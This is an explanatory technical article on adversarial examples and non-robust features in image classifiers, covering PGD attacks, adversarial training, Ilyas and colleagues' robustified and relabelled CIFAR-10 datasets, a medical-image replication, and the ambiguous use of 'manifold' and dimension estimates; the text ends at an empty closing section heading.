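# Non-robust features in image classifiers and how removing them changes the geometry of what is learned

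## Adversarial examples, features and three meanings of "data manifold"

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks. Anyone with access to a network's weights can make it return a wrong label by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. The changed picture is called an adversarial example, and the change is called an adversarial perturbation.

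One explanation attributes adversarial examples partly to the images themselves. Image datasets contain faint patterns that predict the label, so a network trained only for accuracy will learn to use them, and a tiny change to an image can reverse them. Researchers call these patterns non-robust features. Removing them from the training data, or training a network not to rely on them, changes what the network learns. A growing literature describes this as a change in the shape or dimension of a "manifold", but different authors use that word for different sets of points.

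### Classifiers and bounded perturbations

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark with ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so each picture is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to them. The final step takes the outputs of the second-to-last layer, called the penultimate activations, computes one weighted sum of them per class and converts the sums into probabilities. Any information the network uses to classify the picture must therefore be present in the penultimate activations in a form that a weighted sum can use. For this reason, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, treat these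 activations as the features a network has learned.

Standard training adjusts a network's weights to lower its average loss on unmodified training images. The loss is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights shows how to change each weight to lower the loss. An attacker can instead use the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows how to change each pixel to raise it.

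An attack only counts if the change is small, so researchers fix a limit in advance, usually on one of two measures of size. The $\ell_\infty$ norm of a perturbation is its largest change to any single value. A common limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets every colour value move by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A perturbation that moves all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 has an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, but an attacker with an $\ell_2$ limit of 1.74 could instead concentrate most of the change in a handful of pixels and alter them drastically. Both norms only approximate how different two images look to a person. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses the $\ell_\infty$ limit as a stand-in for perceptual similarity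 and leaves better notions to future work.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to find a damaging perturbation within the limit. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit of size $\varepsilon$, it works as follows.

1. Start from a random point within the allowed distance of the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every value by a small step $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss.
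3. Project: if any value has drifted more than $\varepsilon$ from its original, set it back to the edge of the allowed range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, and perhaps start again from other random points and keep the worst result.

One round is $x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\right)$, where $L$ is the loss, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection. Suppose a value is originally 100 on the 0 to 255 scale, with a limit of 8 and a step size of 3. If the gradient stays positive, an attack that begins at 101 moves to 104, then 107, then 110, which the projection cuts back to 108.

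This procedure isn't guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss has many separate peaks. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it reached were far apart but nearly equal in height. They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better than PGD, though they conceded that rare, much higher peaks could exist.

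### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. For each batch of training pictures, the procedure first runs PGD against the network as it currently stands. It then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed pictures, keeping the original labels. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a minimum over a maximum,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right],$$

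where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y$ for the correct label and $\Delta$ for the set of allowed perturbations. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. The price is computation: a ten-step attack makes each update roughly eleven times as expensive. They also found that networks need considerably more capacity to withstand attacks than to classify clean pictures.

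Robustness is usually reported as robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack, for a given norm and size of perturbation. The measured figure is an upper bound, since a stronger attack might break images that survived a weaker one, so researchers now tend to use AutoAttack, a fixed collection of strong attacks. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% on CIFAR-10 in 2017 against their own strongest attack. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) lists 0% robust accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 for a standard network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images, and 71.07% for one of the more robust networks in its comparison.

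### Useful, robust and non-robust features

For some years, researchers mostly looked to the models for the cause of adversarial examples. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first described adversarial examples in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around a picture would hardly ever hit. They likened them to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number and yet have total length zero. Tanay and Griffin, in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), pointed out that the analogy doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange decision rule. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had proposed nearly the opposite explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), that networks behave too much like linear functions. A linear function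 of thousands of pixels adds up the effects of thousands of tiny changes, and if each change has the right sign, the total is large.

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues attributed adversarial vulnerability partly to the data. They argued that a network is vulnerable because it responds to patterns that generalise well to new pictures but are fragile. This also explains transfer, in which a perturbation computed for one network often fools another trained separately, because both networks learned similar patterns from similar data. Their evidence came from rebuilding training sets to keep or remove the fragile patterns. They did not claim to have found the only cause, and they cite Preetum Nakkiran's construction of adversarial examples that exploit no such pattern.

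Their definitions are for a problem with two classes, with the label $y$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$. A feature is any function $f$ from a picture to a number. To make features comparable, they shift and scale each one so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. Then:

- A feature is **$\rho$-useful**, for some $\rho > 0$, if $\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho$. On average the feature has the same sign as the label, and $\rho$ measures how strongly.
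- A useful feature is **$\gamma$-robustly useful**, for some $\gamma > 0$, if $\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$. The infimum is the lowest value an attacker can force by choosing an allowed perturbation $\delta$ separately for each picture, so the feature has to agree with the label even after the worst allowed change.
- A **useful, non-robust feature** is $\rho$-useful for some $\rho$ clearly above zero, but is not $\gamma$-robustly useful for any $\gamma \ge 0$. The attacker can push its average agreement with the label below zero.

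In an invented example, brightness runs from 0 to 255 and the attacker can move every value by up to 8. The strong signal is a patch in the middle of the picture whose average brightness is 60 steps above grey in one class and 60 below in the other, with a standard deviation of 80 across pictures. The faint signal is a fixed pattern of pluses and minuses over 1,600 other values. Each value moves 2 steps along the pattern in one class and 2 steps against it in the other, and also varies independently, with a standard deviation of about 60 steps, for reasons unrelated to the class. Nobody could see a shift of 2 under that much variation, but a feature that averages over the whole pattern reduces the irrelevant variation to $60/\sqrt{1600} = 1.5$.

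The total standard deviation of the strong feature is $\sqrt{60^2+80^2} = 100$, so its usefulness is $60/100 = 0.6$. For the faint feature, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2^2+1.5^2} = 2.5$ and the usefulness is $2/2.5 = 0.8$, so it is the better predictor even though it is invisible. If the attacker moves every value 8 steps the wrong way, the strong feature's usefulness only falls to $(60-8)/100 = 0.52$, but the faint feature's falls to $(2-8)/2.5 = -2.4$, which means it now strongly predicts the wrong class.

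If the variation follows a bell curve, a classifier that uses only the patch is right about 77% of the time on clean pictures and about 74% under attack. A classifier that combines both signals in the most accurate way reaches about 94% on clean pictures but less than 0.1% under attack. Standard training favors the second classifier because its loss rewards usefulness and, unlike the adversarial loss, has no term for fragility.

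Whether a feature counts as robust depends on the allowed perturbations. If the attacker may move each value by only 1 step, the faint pattern keeps a usefulness of $(2-1)/2.5 = 0.4$ and becomes a robust feature, although the images are unchanged. The definitions also classify some features as non-robust even though all their usefulness comes from a robust signal. One example is the sum of the patch brightness and a large multiple of some fragile pattern unrelated to the class. The sum predicts the label because of the patch, but an attacker can reverse that prediction by changing the fragile pattern, so the feature qualifies as useful and non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this gap and argue that their experiments rule out such combinations, because a network could not have generalised from them.

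### Three sets of points

In geometry, a manifold is a set that looks flat from close up, as a bent wire looks like a straight line and a rolled sheet looks like a plane. Its dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move without leaving it, so the wire has dimension one and the sheet has dimension two, regardless of the dimension of the surrounding space. In the literature on adversarial examples, the word "manifold" refers to at least three objects.

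The first is the **image manifold**, which is defined without reference to any network. Choosing 3,072 colour values at random gives static, and the pictures a camera could take fill only a tiny part of the space. The manifold hypothesis holds that complex data of this kind has far fewer intrinsic dimensions than coordinates, and Kaufman and Azencot (2023) take it as their starting point in *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds*. The image manifold need not be one connected piece. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, cite evidence that different classes lie on separate manifolds with different dimensions.

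The second meaning is the **class region**, the set of all inputs that a particular network confidently assigns to one class. Salvatore and colleagues call it the perceptual manifold and define it for CIFAR-10 as all inputs with pixel values between 0 and 1 to which the network gives more than 90% probability of that class. The region for "cat" includes any image of static that the network labels "cat" with that confidence. "Manifold" is strictly an awkward name, because the region has the full 3,072 dimensions of the input space for every network. The network's probabilities change continuously with the input, so a small enough step in any direction from a point inside the region stays inside it, except at the edges of the pixel range. Networks differ in how far the region extends in each direction, and measurements of its "dimension" are best understood as measurements of that extent.

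The last meaning is the **representation manifold**, the set of activations a layer produces for real pictures of a class. It lies in a different space, with one axis per unit in the layer, and it depends on the network and the layer as well as the pictures. Kaufman and Azencot describe an earlier finding that the estimated dimension rises over the first layers and then falls, and they show that curvature cannot be inferred from dimension.

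One network can have a smaller class region than another but a more spread-out representation, even though the image manifold is the same for both. Suppose pictures have only three values, and in every real picture the second and third are zero while the first is positive for cats and negative for dogs. The image manifold is then a line. One network classifies a picture as a cat whenever the first value is positive, so its cat region is half of the whole space. Another also requires the other two values to be close to zero, so its cat region is a thin tube around the positive half of the line. Both classify every real picture correctly. The first might represent cats in its penultimate layer by the first value alone, which gives a straight line of activations. The second might bend that line into an almost closed circle, which spreads over two directions.

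Editing the data can shrink the image manifold while enlarging the class region the network learns. Suppose real pictures vary along some direction and a filter removes that variation. The image manifold loses a dimension, but nothing in the training set now penalises the network for how it responds along that direction, so the class region can extend further along it. A drop in the dimension of one object is therefore not evidence of a drop in the dimension of another.

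### Two ways to count dimensions

The participation ratio counts the directions that carry the variance of a set of points. One computes the covariance matrix of the points, whose eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions, and then

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

For eigenvalues 4, 1, 1 and 0, the sum is 6 and its square is 36. The sum of their squares is $16 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 18$, so the ratio is $36/18 = 2$. Three directions have some variance, but the ratio is below 3 because one of them has most of it. The ratio would be 4 if all the eigenvalues were equal and positive, and 1 if only one were positive.

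A few high-variance directions can keep the participation ratio low even when the data vary in many others. One eigenvalue of 100 and a hundred eigenvalues of 1 give a ratio just under 4, although the data vary in 101 directions. The ratio also doesn't account for curvature, so points spread evenly around a circle score 2 even though the circle is a one-dimensional curve. The number of samples also limits the ratio. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* that $N$ points always fit in a flat space of $N-1$ dimensions, so 500 samples can never yield a participation ratio above 499.

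The two-nearest-neighbour estimate tries to count the directions within the set itself, bends included. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, start from the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ between a point and its closest and second-closest neighbours. The idea rests on how volume grows. In $d$ dimensions, the volume of a ball grows as its radius to the power $d$. If points lie evenly around the chosen point, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches out to the second, so the chance that it sits closer than $r_2/\mu$ is $\mu^{-d}$. In high dimensions almost all of the ball's volume is near its surface, and the two neighbours end up at nearly the same distance. It follows that the logarithm of the ratio $r_2/r_1$ averages $1/d$, whatever the density of the points, and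 one can turn this around:

$$\hat d = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(r_{2,i}/r_{1,i}\right)}.$$

If the average log ratio is 0.05, the estimated dimension is $1/0.05 = 20$, and the second neighbour is typically about 5% farther away than the first. *intRinsic* (Denti, 2021) gives this maximum-likelihood version with $n-1$ in place of $n$, which removes a small bias but makes little difference for large samples.

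Facco and colleagues originally fitted a straight line to the distribution of ratios instead, and discarded the largest tenth of them. This trimming can change the estimate a great deal. On a heavy-tailed sample in 20 dimensions, the fit estimated the dimension as 6.05 with every point and 22.16 after trimming. On a rolled-up sheet, the estimate was 2.01 either way.

The estimated dimension also depends on scale. Facco and colleagues added slight noise in 20 directions to points on a plane. With around 1,000 points the estimate stayed at 2, but with more points, neighbours were so close together that the noise began to count as extra dimensions. For handwritten 2s from the MNIST digit collection, they used the estimate of 13.4, which was stable between 300 and 500 pictures.

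In high dimensions the estimate usually comes out too low. The derivation assumes that points are evenly dense at least as far out as the second neighbour, which holds only if the neighbours are close. But halving the distance between neighbours takes $2^d$ times as many points, which is infeasible for $d$ in the hundreds. With any practical sample, the neighbours are about as far away as the set is wide. In a 100-dimensional ball, over 99% of the volume lies in the outermost 5% of the radius, so nearly every point is near the edge. A ball drawn around such a point extends outside the set, so enlarging it takes in fewer new points than the power law predicts, and the formula converts this slower growth into a lower dimension.

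Binnie and colleagues confirm that underestimation is common but warn against assuming it always happens. They often found estimates that were too high on the set of rotation matrices, which has no edge. Salvatore and colleagues report their two-nearest-neighbour figures for class regions as lower bounds, with at least 500 for a standard network against about 20 for real pictures of the same class. The participation ratios for the same two sets are about 3,060 and 10. A lower bound of 500 is enough to show that the network's region is far larger than the set of real pictures. It is much weaker support for ranking two networks whose regions are both large, because their estimates may fall short by different amounts.

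Dimension estimates for representation manifolds have a deeper problem than underestimation. Schulte and Rügamer prove that the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next in nearly all common networks. The layers of these networks are Lipschitz, meaning that a small change to the input can change the output by at most a fixed multiple of that change, so they cannot turn a curve into a surface. Yet the estimates rise over the early layers, even for images of a single class, so they cannot simply differ from the true dimension by a constant error. Schulte and Rügamer found that the estimates closely follow how evenly the variance spreads over the eigenvalues of the activations. The participation ratio measures nearly the same thing, so a two-nearest-neighbour estimate for a network's activations is also safest to interpret as a measure of spread.

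## Rebuilding a dataset to keep or remove non-robust features

Any function from an image to a number counts as a feature, so nobody can list all of CIFAR-10's non-robust features and delete them. Ilyas and colleagues instead used trained networks to determine which features to keep. An adversarially trained network should rely mostly on robust features, and a standard network on a mixture of robust and non-robust ones. They rebuilt the training images so that, as far as possible, only the features a chosen network uses would still predict the label. They then ran standard training on the rebuilt images and tested the new network on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set.

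### Matching a robust network's activations

The robustified dataset begins with a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, which they trained adversarially against perturbations of $\ell_2$ length up to 0.5. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, a perturbation of that length moves each value by a little over 2 of its 255 brightness steps. Write $g(x)$ for the list of 2,048 penultimate activations that this network computes for a picture $x$. For each training picture $x$ with label $y$, the procedure is:

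1. Draw another training picture $x_0$ at random, whatever its class.
2. Measure the distance $\|g(x_0) - g(x)\|_2$ between the two lists of activations, and compute its gradient with respect to the pixels of $x_0$.
3. Move the pixels by 0.1 in $\ell_2$ length, in the direction that brings the activations closer together. Reset any value that has left the range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 1,000 steps, and save the final picture $x_r$ with the label $y$.

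If $x$ is an image of a frog and $x_0$ is an image of a truck, the procedure changes the truck image until the robust network's activations for it nearly equal those for the frog image, then adds it to the new training set with the label "frog". This resembles an adversarial attack, but the total change has no limit, and the final image looks like a frog to people too.

Let $\rho(f)$ be the usefulness of a feature $f$ on the original pictures and $\rho_R(f)$ its usefulness on the rebuilt ones. The goal is $\rho_R(f) = \rho(f)$ for the robust network's features, meaning its penultimate activations, and $\rho_R(f) = 0$ for all others. Matching the activations keeps the network's features about as useful as they were. Making every other feature useless is harder because nobody can list them all. Starting from a random picture is meant to do this.

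Many different pictures produce the same activations. The network maps 3,072 numbers to 2,048, so from a typical picture there are at least 1,024 directions in which a very small move changes no activation. Gradient descent changes the starting picture only to match the activations, so patterns that don't affect them stay as they were. Starting from $x$ itself would return $x$ unchanged, including its fragile patterns. Starting from another picture of the same class would preserve patterns typical of that class. The class of a randomly chosen starting picture is unrelated to $y$, so on average its leftover patterns don't predict $y$.

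This argument assumes that the search doesn't change the features it isn't optimising. If gradient descent also added some of the faint patterns typical of frogs while producing frog-like activations, those patterns would predict the label again.

The invented two-class pictures from earlier, with a strong central patch and a faint pattern over 1,600 values, illustrate the intended effect. A robust network uses only the patch, so the gradient is zero everywhere else and the search changes only the patch. The faint pattern stays as it was in the random starting picture, which is equally likely to come from either class. In the rebuilt data, the patch keeps its usefulness of 0.6, while the pattern's usefulness falls from 0.8 to 0. Since the pattern no longer helps predict the class, standard training produces the classifier that is right about 77% of the time on clean pictures and 74% under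 attack.

As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made the non-robust dataset in the same way from a standard network. Its pictures look more like the random start than the target, so their labels seem wrong to a person. The invented pictures suggest why the random start stays visible. If the standard network combines patch and pattern into a single score in the most accurate way, an average change of one step along the pattern moves the score as much as about 95 steps of patch brightness. For a patch of a few hundred values, gradient descent therefore makes almost all its changes in the faint pattern. The resulting picture has the visible patch of $x_0$ and the invisible pattern of $x$.

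### What standard training learns from the rebuilt pictures

The table gives accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, clean and under attacks of two $\ell_2$ sizes. The last two rows come from versions that started each search from random noise and ran it for 10,000 steps.

| Training | Clean | Attack, $\ell_2$ 0.25 | Attack, $\ell_2$ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
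| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, robustified dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, non-robust dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |
| Standard, robustified dataset from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Standard, non-robust dataset from noise | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0% |

Training on the robust dataset instead of the original images raised robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.25 from 4.49% to 48.20%, with no attack in the training loss. Optimised images differ from photographs in many ways, any of which might have made the new network harder to fool. However, the non-robust dataset went through the same optimisation and gave 0.82%, so the gain depends on which network supplied the activations.

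A network can also look robust because its gradients mislead the attack. To check for this, Ilyas and colleagues ran PGD for up to 2,500 steps and a different attack loss for 1,000 steps, searching over step sizes each time. Accuracy never fell by more than 2 points and levelled off at 48.27%. They also got the same results when they trained architectures other than the one that supplied the activations, which rules out the images merely encoding the original network's weights.

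Robust accuracy also gives some information about how close real pictures lie to the edge of the set of inputs that a network labels correctly. PGD found an edge within 0.5 of every test picture that the standard network classified correctly. For the network trained on robustified pictures, PGD found no edge within 0.5 for about 22% of the test set. These distances don't show how far the set extends away from real pictures, or in how many directions.

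Engstrom, Ilyas and their co-authors replied to their critics in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). They conclude only that the robustified dataset is a counterexample to any claim that some standard ingredient of training, such as stochastic gradient descent or an oversized network, produces vulnerability regardless of the data. They add that a dataset may contain useful non-robust features that only some architectures can learn.

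### Why the robustified dataset falls short of adversarial training

Standard training on the robustified dataset gives robust accuracy 34 points below adversarial training at an attack size of 0.25, and 49 points below at 0.5. To find out where the robustness is lost, Ilyas and colleagues attacked the network trained on the robustified dataset at 0.25 on three sets of pictures. Its robust accuracy was 77.33% on its training pictures, 62.49% on test pictures robustified by the same procedure, and 48.27% on the ordinary test set.

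Accuracy falls about 15 points from robustified training pictures to robustified test pictures. This is a generalisation gap, as the network has partly memorised its training set. Accuracy falls about 14 points further on ordinary photographs because of a shift in the data, since they differ from the rebuilt pictures and the network never trained on them.

Neither loss explains why robust accuracy reaches only 77.33% on the training images. The robustified data make fragile patterns less useful to learn, but standard training on that data can't enforce a margin around each image the way the adversarial loss does.

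In a later replication, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found a similar gain at small attack sizes and a much larger shortfall at large ones. They used $\ell_\infty$ limits and took their activations from a network trained adversarially at 8/255. Standard training on their robustified dataset gave 84.5% clean accuracy and 42.2% under attack at 3/255, against 3.7% for a standard network. At 8/255, accuracy fell to 2.0%, while the source network kept 61.6%. Their attack targets one particular wrong class, which is harder than causing any error, so an untargeted attack could only lower these figures. They attribute the shortfall to non-robust features that re-emerge in the new network.

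### Adversarial examples with the "wrong" labels

The robustified dataset shows that networks become less fragile when fragile patterns stop predicting the label. It doesn't show that the fragile patterns carry enough information to classify by. The non-robust dataset hints at this with its 87.68% clean accuracy, but its pictures can change by any amount, so some visible trace of the target may survive. For a cleaner test, Ilyas and colleagues built relabelled datasets, in which every change is too small to see:

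1. Train a standard network $C$ on the original pictures.
2. For each training picture $x$ with label $y$, choose a target class $t$.
3. Run PGD for 100 steps to find the picture within an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.5 from $x$ for which $C$'s loss on the label $t$ is lowest.
4. Save the perturbed picture with the label $t$, and discard $y$.

They chose $t$ in two ways. In $D_{rand}$ it is a random class. In $D_{det}$ every label shifts by one, so every cat becomes a "deer" and every truck an "airplane". To a person, both datasets look like ordinary photographs with wrong labels, because the perturbations are too small to make a cat look like a deer. The original network, however, classifies the perturbed cat as a deer.

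They then trained new networks on these datasets and tested them on ordinary, correctly labeled pictures. They repeated the experiment on a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with the classes grouped into nine kinds of animal and a perturbation limit of 3. As a control on CIFAR-10, they built both datasets from an adversarially trained network instead of a standard one.

| Training set | CIFAR-10, standard source | CIFAR-10, robust source | Nine-class ImageNet, standard source |
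|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | – | 96.6% |
| Relabelled at random ($D_{rand}$) | 63.3% | 25.2% | 87.9% |
| Relabelled by fixed rule ($D_{det}$) | 43.7% | 5.8% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy, so networks trained only on apparently mislabelled pictures had learned a good deal about the real classes. Crawford and colleagues got 62.0% and 33.4% when they repeated the two CIFAR-10 experiments. Ilyas and colleagues also tested their networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test pictures for the same ten classes, in case years of tuning on the standard test set had inflated the results. The networks reached 55% with random relabelling and 44% with the fixed rule.

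The ImageNet figures need a different baseline. Dogs make up 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes in the subset, so if the test pictures follow the same proportions, always answering "dog" would score about 58%. A network couldn't have learned to do this from the relabelled data, because random relabelling makes all nine labels about equally common and the fixed rule gives the dogs another label. But a score of 64.4% on this subset is still less impressive than it would be with nine equally common classes.

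Adversarial perturbations could in principle be accidents of one network. For example, the network might give a large weight to a direction along which real pictures of different classes don't differ. Engstrom and colleagues point out that relabelled data would then be useless, because a new network trained on it would learn to rely on that direction and do no better than chance on real pictures.

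### Why the fixed rule is the harder test

Random relabelling may still let a network learn from robust features. An attack that pushes a picture toward class $t$ may also shift its robust features slightly toward $t$. These features are unrelated to the random label before the attack, so even a slight shift leaves them correlated with it.

Suppose the attacker moves every value in the invented pictures by up to 8 steps toward a random target class. Half the pictures already belong to the target class and half to the other, so before the attack the patch doesn't predict the new label. Afterwards the patch is on average 8 steps closer to the target class. The patch varies by 100 steps from picture to picture, so its usefulness in the relabelled data is only 0.08. Yet a classifier that used only the patch, and no non-robust feature, would learn the correct direction from it and classify 77%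 of ordinary pictures correctly.

Under the fixed rule, each picture gets the label of the opposite class. After the attack, a picture from the bright-patch class has a patch average of 52 but the label of the dark-patch class. A classifier that used only the patch would learn the relation backwards and get 23% of ordinary pictures right. The attack also moves the average along the faint pattern from 2 in one direction to 6 in the other, which matches the new label. Because 6 is four standard deviations, the best classifier for this data relies almost entirely on the pattern. It gets about 88% of ordinary pictures right, even though the patch biases it slightly toward the wrong class.

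On CIFAR-10, a network trained on $D_{det}$ can do well on the real test set only if it relies more on the planted signal than on the visible content, which points to a different class. Ilyas and colleagues measured this by testing the same network against the true labels and against labels shifted by one class. Its predictions matched the true labels on 43.7% of test images and the shifted labels on 16.2%.

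The control from a robust network gives the reverse pattern, with 5.8% agreement with the true labels and 65.5% with the shifted ones. A perturbation of size 0.5 rarely changes a robust network's prediction, so the attack adds little evidence for the new class. The visible content then predicts the label best, and the new network learns to label cats as "deer". The control also uses relabelling and PGD, so they can't by themselves explain the 43.7%.

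With random labels, the robust source still gave 25.2% accuracy, well above chance, which suggests that some robust signal leaks through. Ilyas and colleagues report the accuracy at the end of training in these experiments, not the best accuracy along the way. In the robust-source runs, test accuracy declined as training went on. They had no sound way to stop early, because a validation set relabelled the same way wouldn't predict accuracy on real images.

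*Wide Two-Layer Networks Can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) proves a version of the relabelling result for such networks. It shows that the perturbations contain enough class-specific information for the network to generalise, and that its predictions coincide with those of a classifier trained on clean pictures with correct labels. The agreement is much looser for deep networks on real photographs, where training on the relabelled CIFAR-10 images gives 43.7% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training.

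### The transfer experiment

If adversarial examples transfer because separately trained networks learn similar non-robust features, then perturbations computed for ResNet-50 should more easily fool architectures that readily learn the features ResNet-50 uses. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and ResNet-50 itself.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* reports two measurements for each architecture. The first is its accuracy on the real test set after training on the $D_{det}$ pictures built from a ResNet-50, which gauges how well it learns that network's non-robust features. The second is how often adversarial examples computed for the ResNet-50 fooled a standard classifier of the same architecture. The accuracies ranged from roughly 25% to 50% and the transfer rates from roughly 60% to 100%, and architectures with higher accuracy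 also had higher transfer rates. The relation held when a transfer counted only if the standard classifier gave the wrong answer the attacker had chosen.

Five points from one source network are a small sample, and the source architecture is one of the five. Architectures similar to ResNet-50 might also share some of its accidental quirks, which would raise the transfer rate regardless of the data. Shared quirks can't explain the accuracy figures, however, because accuracy is measured on real, unmodified pictures. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations designed not to transfer, which add a sixth point at the low-transfer end. Networks can't learn a good classifier from these perturbations, and Engstrom and colleagues report that the point falls on the same trend line.

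### The same design on medical images

The abundance of useful non-robust features might be peculiar to CIFAR-10, whose pictures are tiny photographs of everyday things. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random relabelling on five sets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images. The sets contain tissue slides, chest X-rays, retinal scans, CT slices and breast ultrasound, all resized to 32 by 32 pixels. They used a different architecture, a WideResNet, and an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255 with 100 steps of PGD. They relabelled only pictures that the original network had classified correctly. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy of each class so that a common diagnosis can't inflate the score.

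Networks trained on the relabelled pictures beat chance by a wide margin on all five sets. They reached 59.24% on the tissue slides (PathMNIST), where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on the chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), where guessing gives 50%. Doubling the perturbation limit to 8/255 helped slightly on some sets and hurt on others, but accuracy stayed well above chance. Mouton and colleagues didn't include a version relabelled by a fixed rule, so it is unclear how much of this accuracy came from slightly shifted robust features. The networks scored essentially zero on AutoAttack at 4/255, which suggests that the signal they learned was fragile.

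They also trained networks adversarially on the original pictures, which discourages the use of non-robust features. Balanced accuracy on clean test images fell from 88.55% to 76.08% for the tissue slides and from 82.90% to 72.60% for the retinal scans (OctMNIST). Across the five datasets, the drop was between 2 and 12 points. The adversarially trained networks kept between 57% and 74% accuracy under AutoAttack. The missing features may not explain the whole drop in clean accuracy, because adversarial training also gives the network a harder problem to fit, and a network of fixed size may do worse on clean images for that reason.

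On test images artificially damaged by blurring, noise, changed contrast or JPEG compression, the ranking reversed. Adversarial training raised accuracy from 24.89% to 45.78% on the damaged tissue slides and from 27.72% to 60.90% on the damaged retinal scans. The adversarially trained network did best on every damaged set except the chest X-rays. In these images, vulnerability to attack and vulnerability to ordinary damage mostly went together, though a feature that an attacker can reverse could still survive blur. Networks trained only on non-robust features scored barely above chance on damaged images, except on the chest X-rays.

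Mouton and colleagues caution that they tested only artificial damage, not images from a different hospital or scanner. They also skipped the usual step of adding such damage to the training images, which might have narrowed the difference.

### What "removed" means

The robustified pictures still contain faint patterns inherited from their random starts, but these patterns no longer predict the label, or predict it less well. No one identified a non-robust feature and erased it in any of these experiments. "Removed" therefore describes a relation between pictures and labels across a whole dataset, and you can't tell from a single picture whether it holds.

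The construction acts as a filter. The search that produces $x_r$ starts from a picture independent of the original picture $x$ and depends on $x$ only through the activations $g(x)$. All information about $x$ in $x_r$ must therefore come through the 2,048 numbers that one network computed. Anything those numbers don't encode is lost, including robust features the network never learned. This may partly explain why clean accuracy after training on the robustified dataset is 85.40%, below the 90.83% of the network that supplied the activations.

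The relabelled datasets also carry one network's features, but in a different way. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) interprets training on them as an indirect form of distillation, which means training one network to reproduce the behaviour of another. To show that perturbations aren't needed, Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, reaching 63.1% test accuracy, then used it to label the training set and kept only the pictures it labelled incorrectly. A new network trained on these 18,768 unmodified pictures with their wrong labels reached 49.7% on the real test set. In another experiment, a classifier of handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing, and a new network trained on those pictures classified 91.04% of real digits correctly.

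Engstrom and colleagues accept the comparison and reply that their hypothesis describes feature distillation, because a new network can generalise from another's features only if those features are useful on real pictures. In Wallace's experiment, the labels come from the network, so they encode what it has learned. In $D_{det}$ the label follows from the true class by a simple rule, and in $D_{rand}$ it is random, so everything the new network learns from the old one in those datasets has to come from the perturbations. Wallace's result makes learning from wrong labels less mysterious, but it doesn't give another source for the signal in the relabelled pictures.

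Because the filter is a network, its flaws carry over into the data. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 loses about 20 points of accuracy under an attack of size 0.5, the size it was trained against, so some of the features it relies on are still fragile. Matching its activations copies those features too. A network trained with a different norm or perturbation limit would keep different features.

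## Tests of whether the isolated signals are features and whether removal is complete

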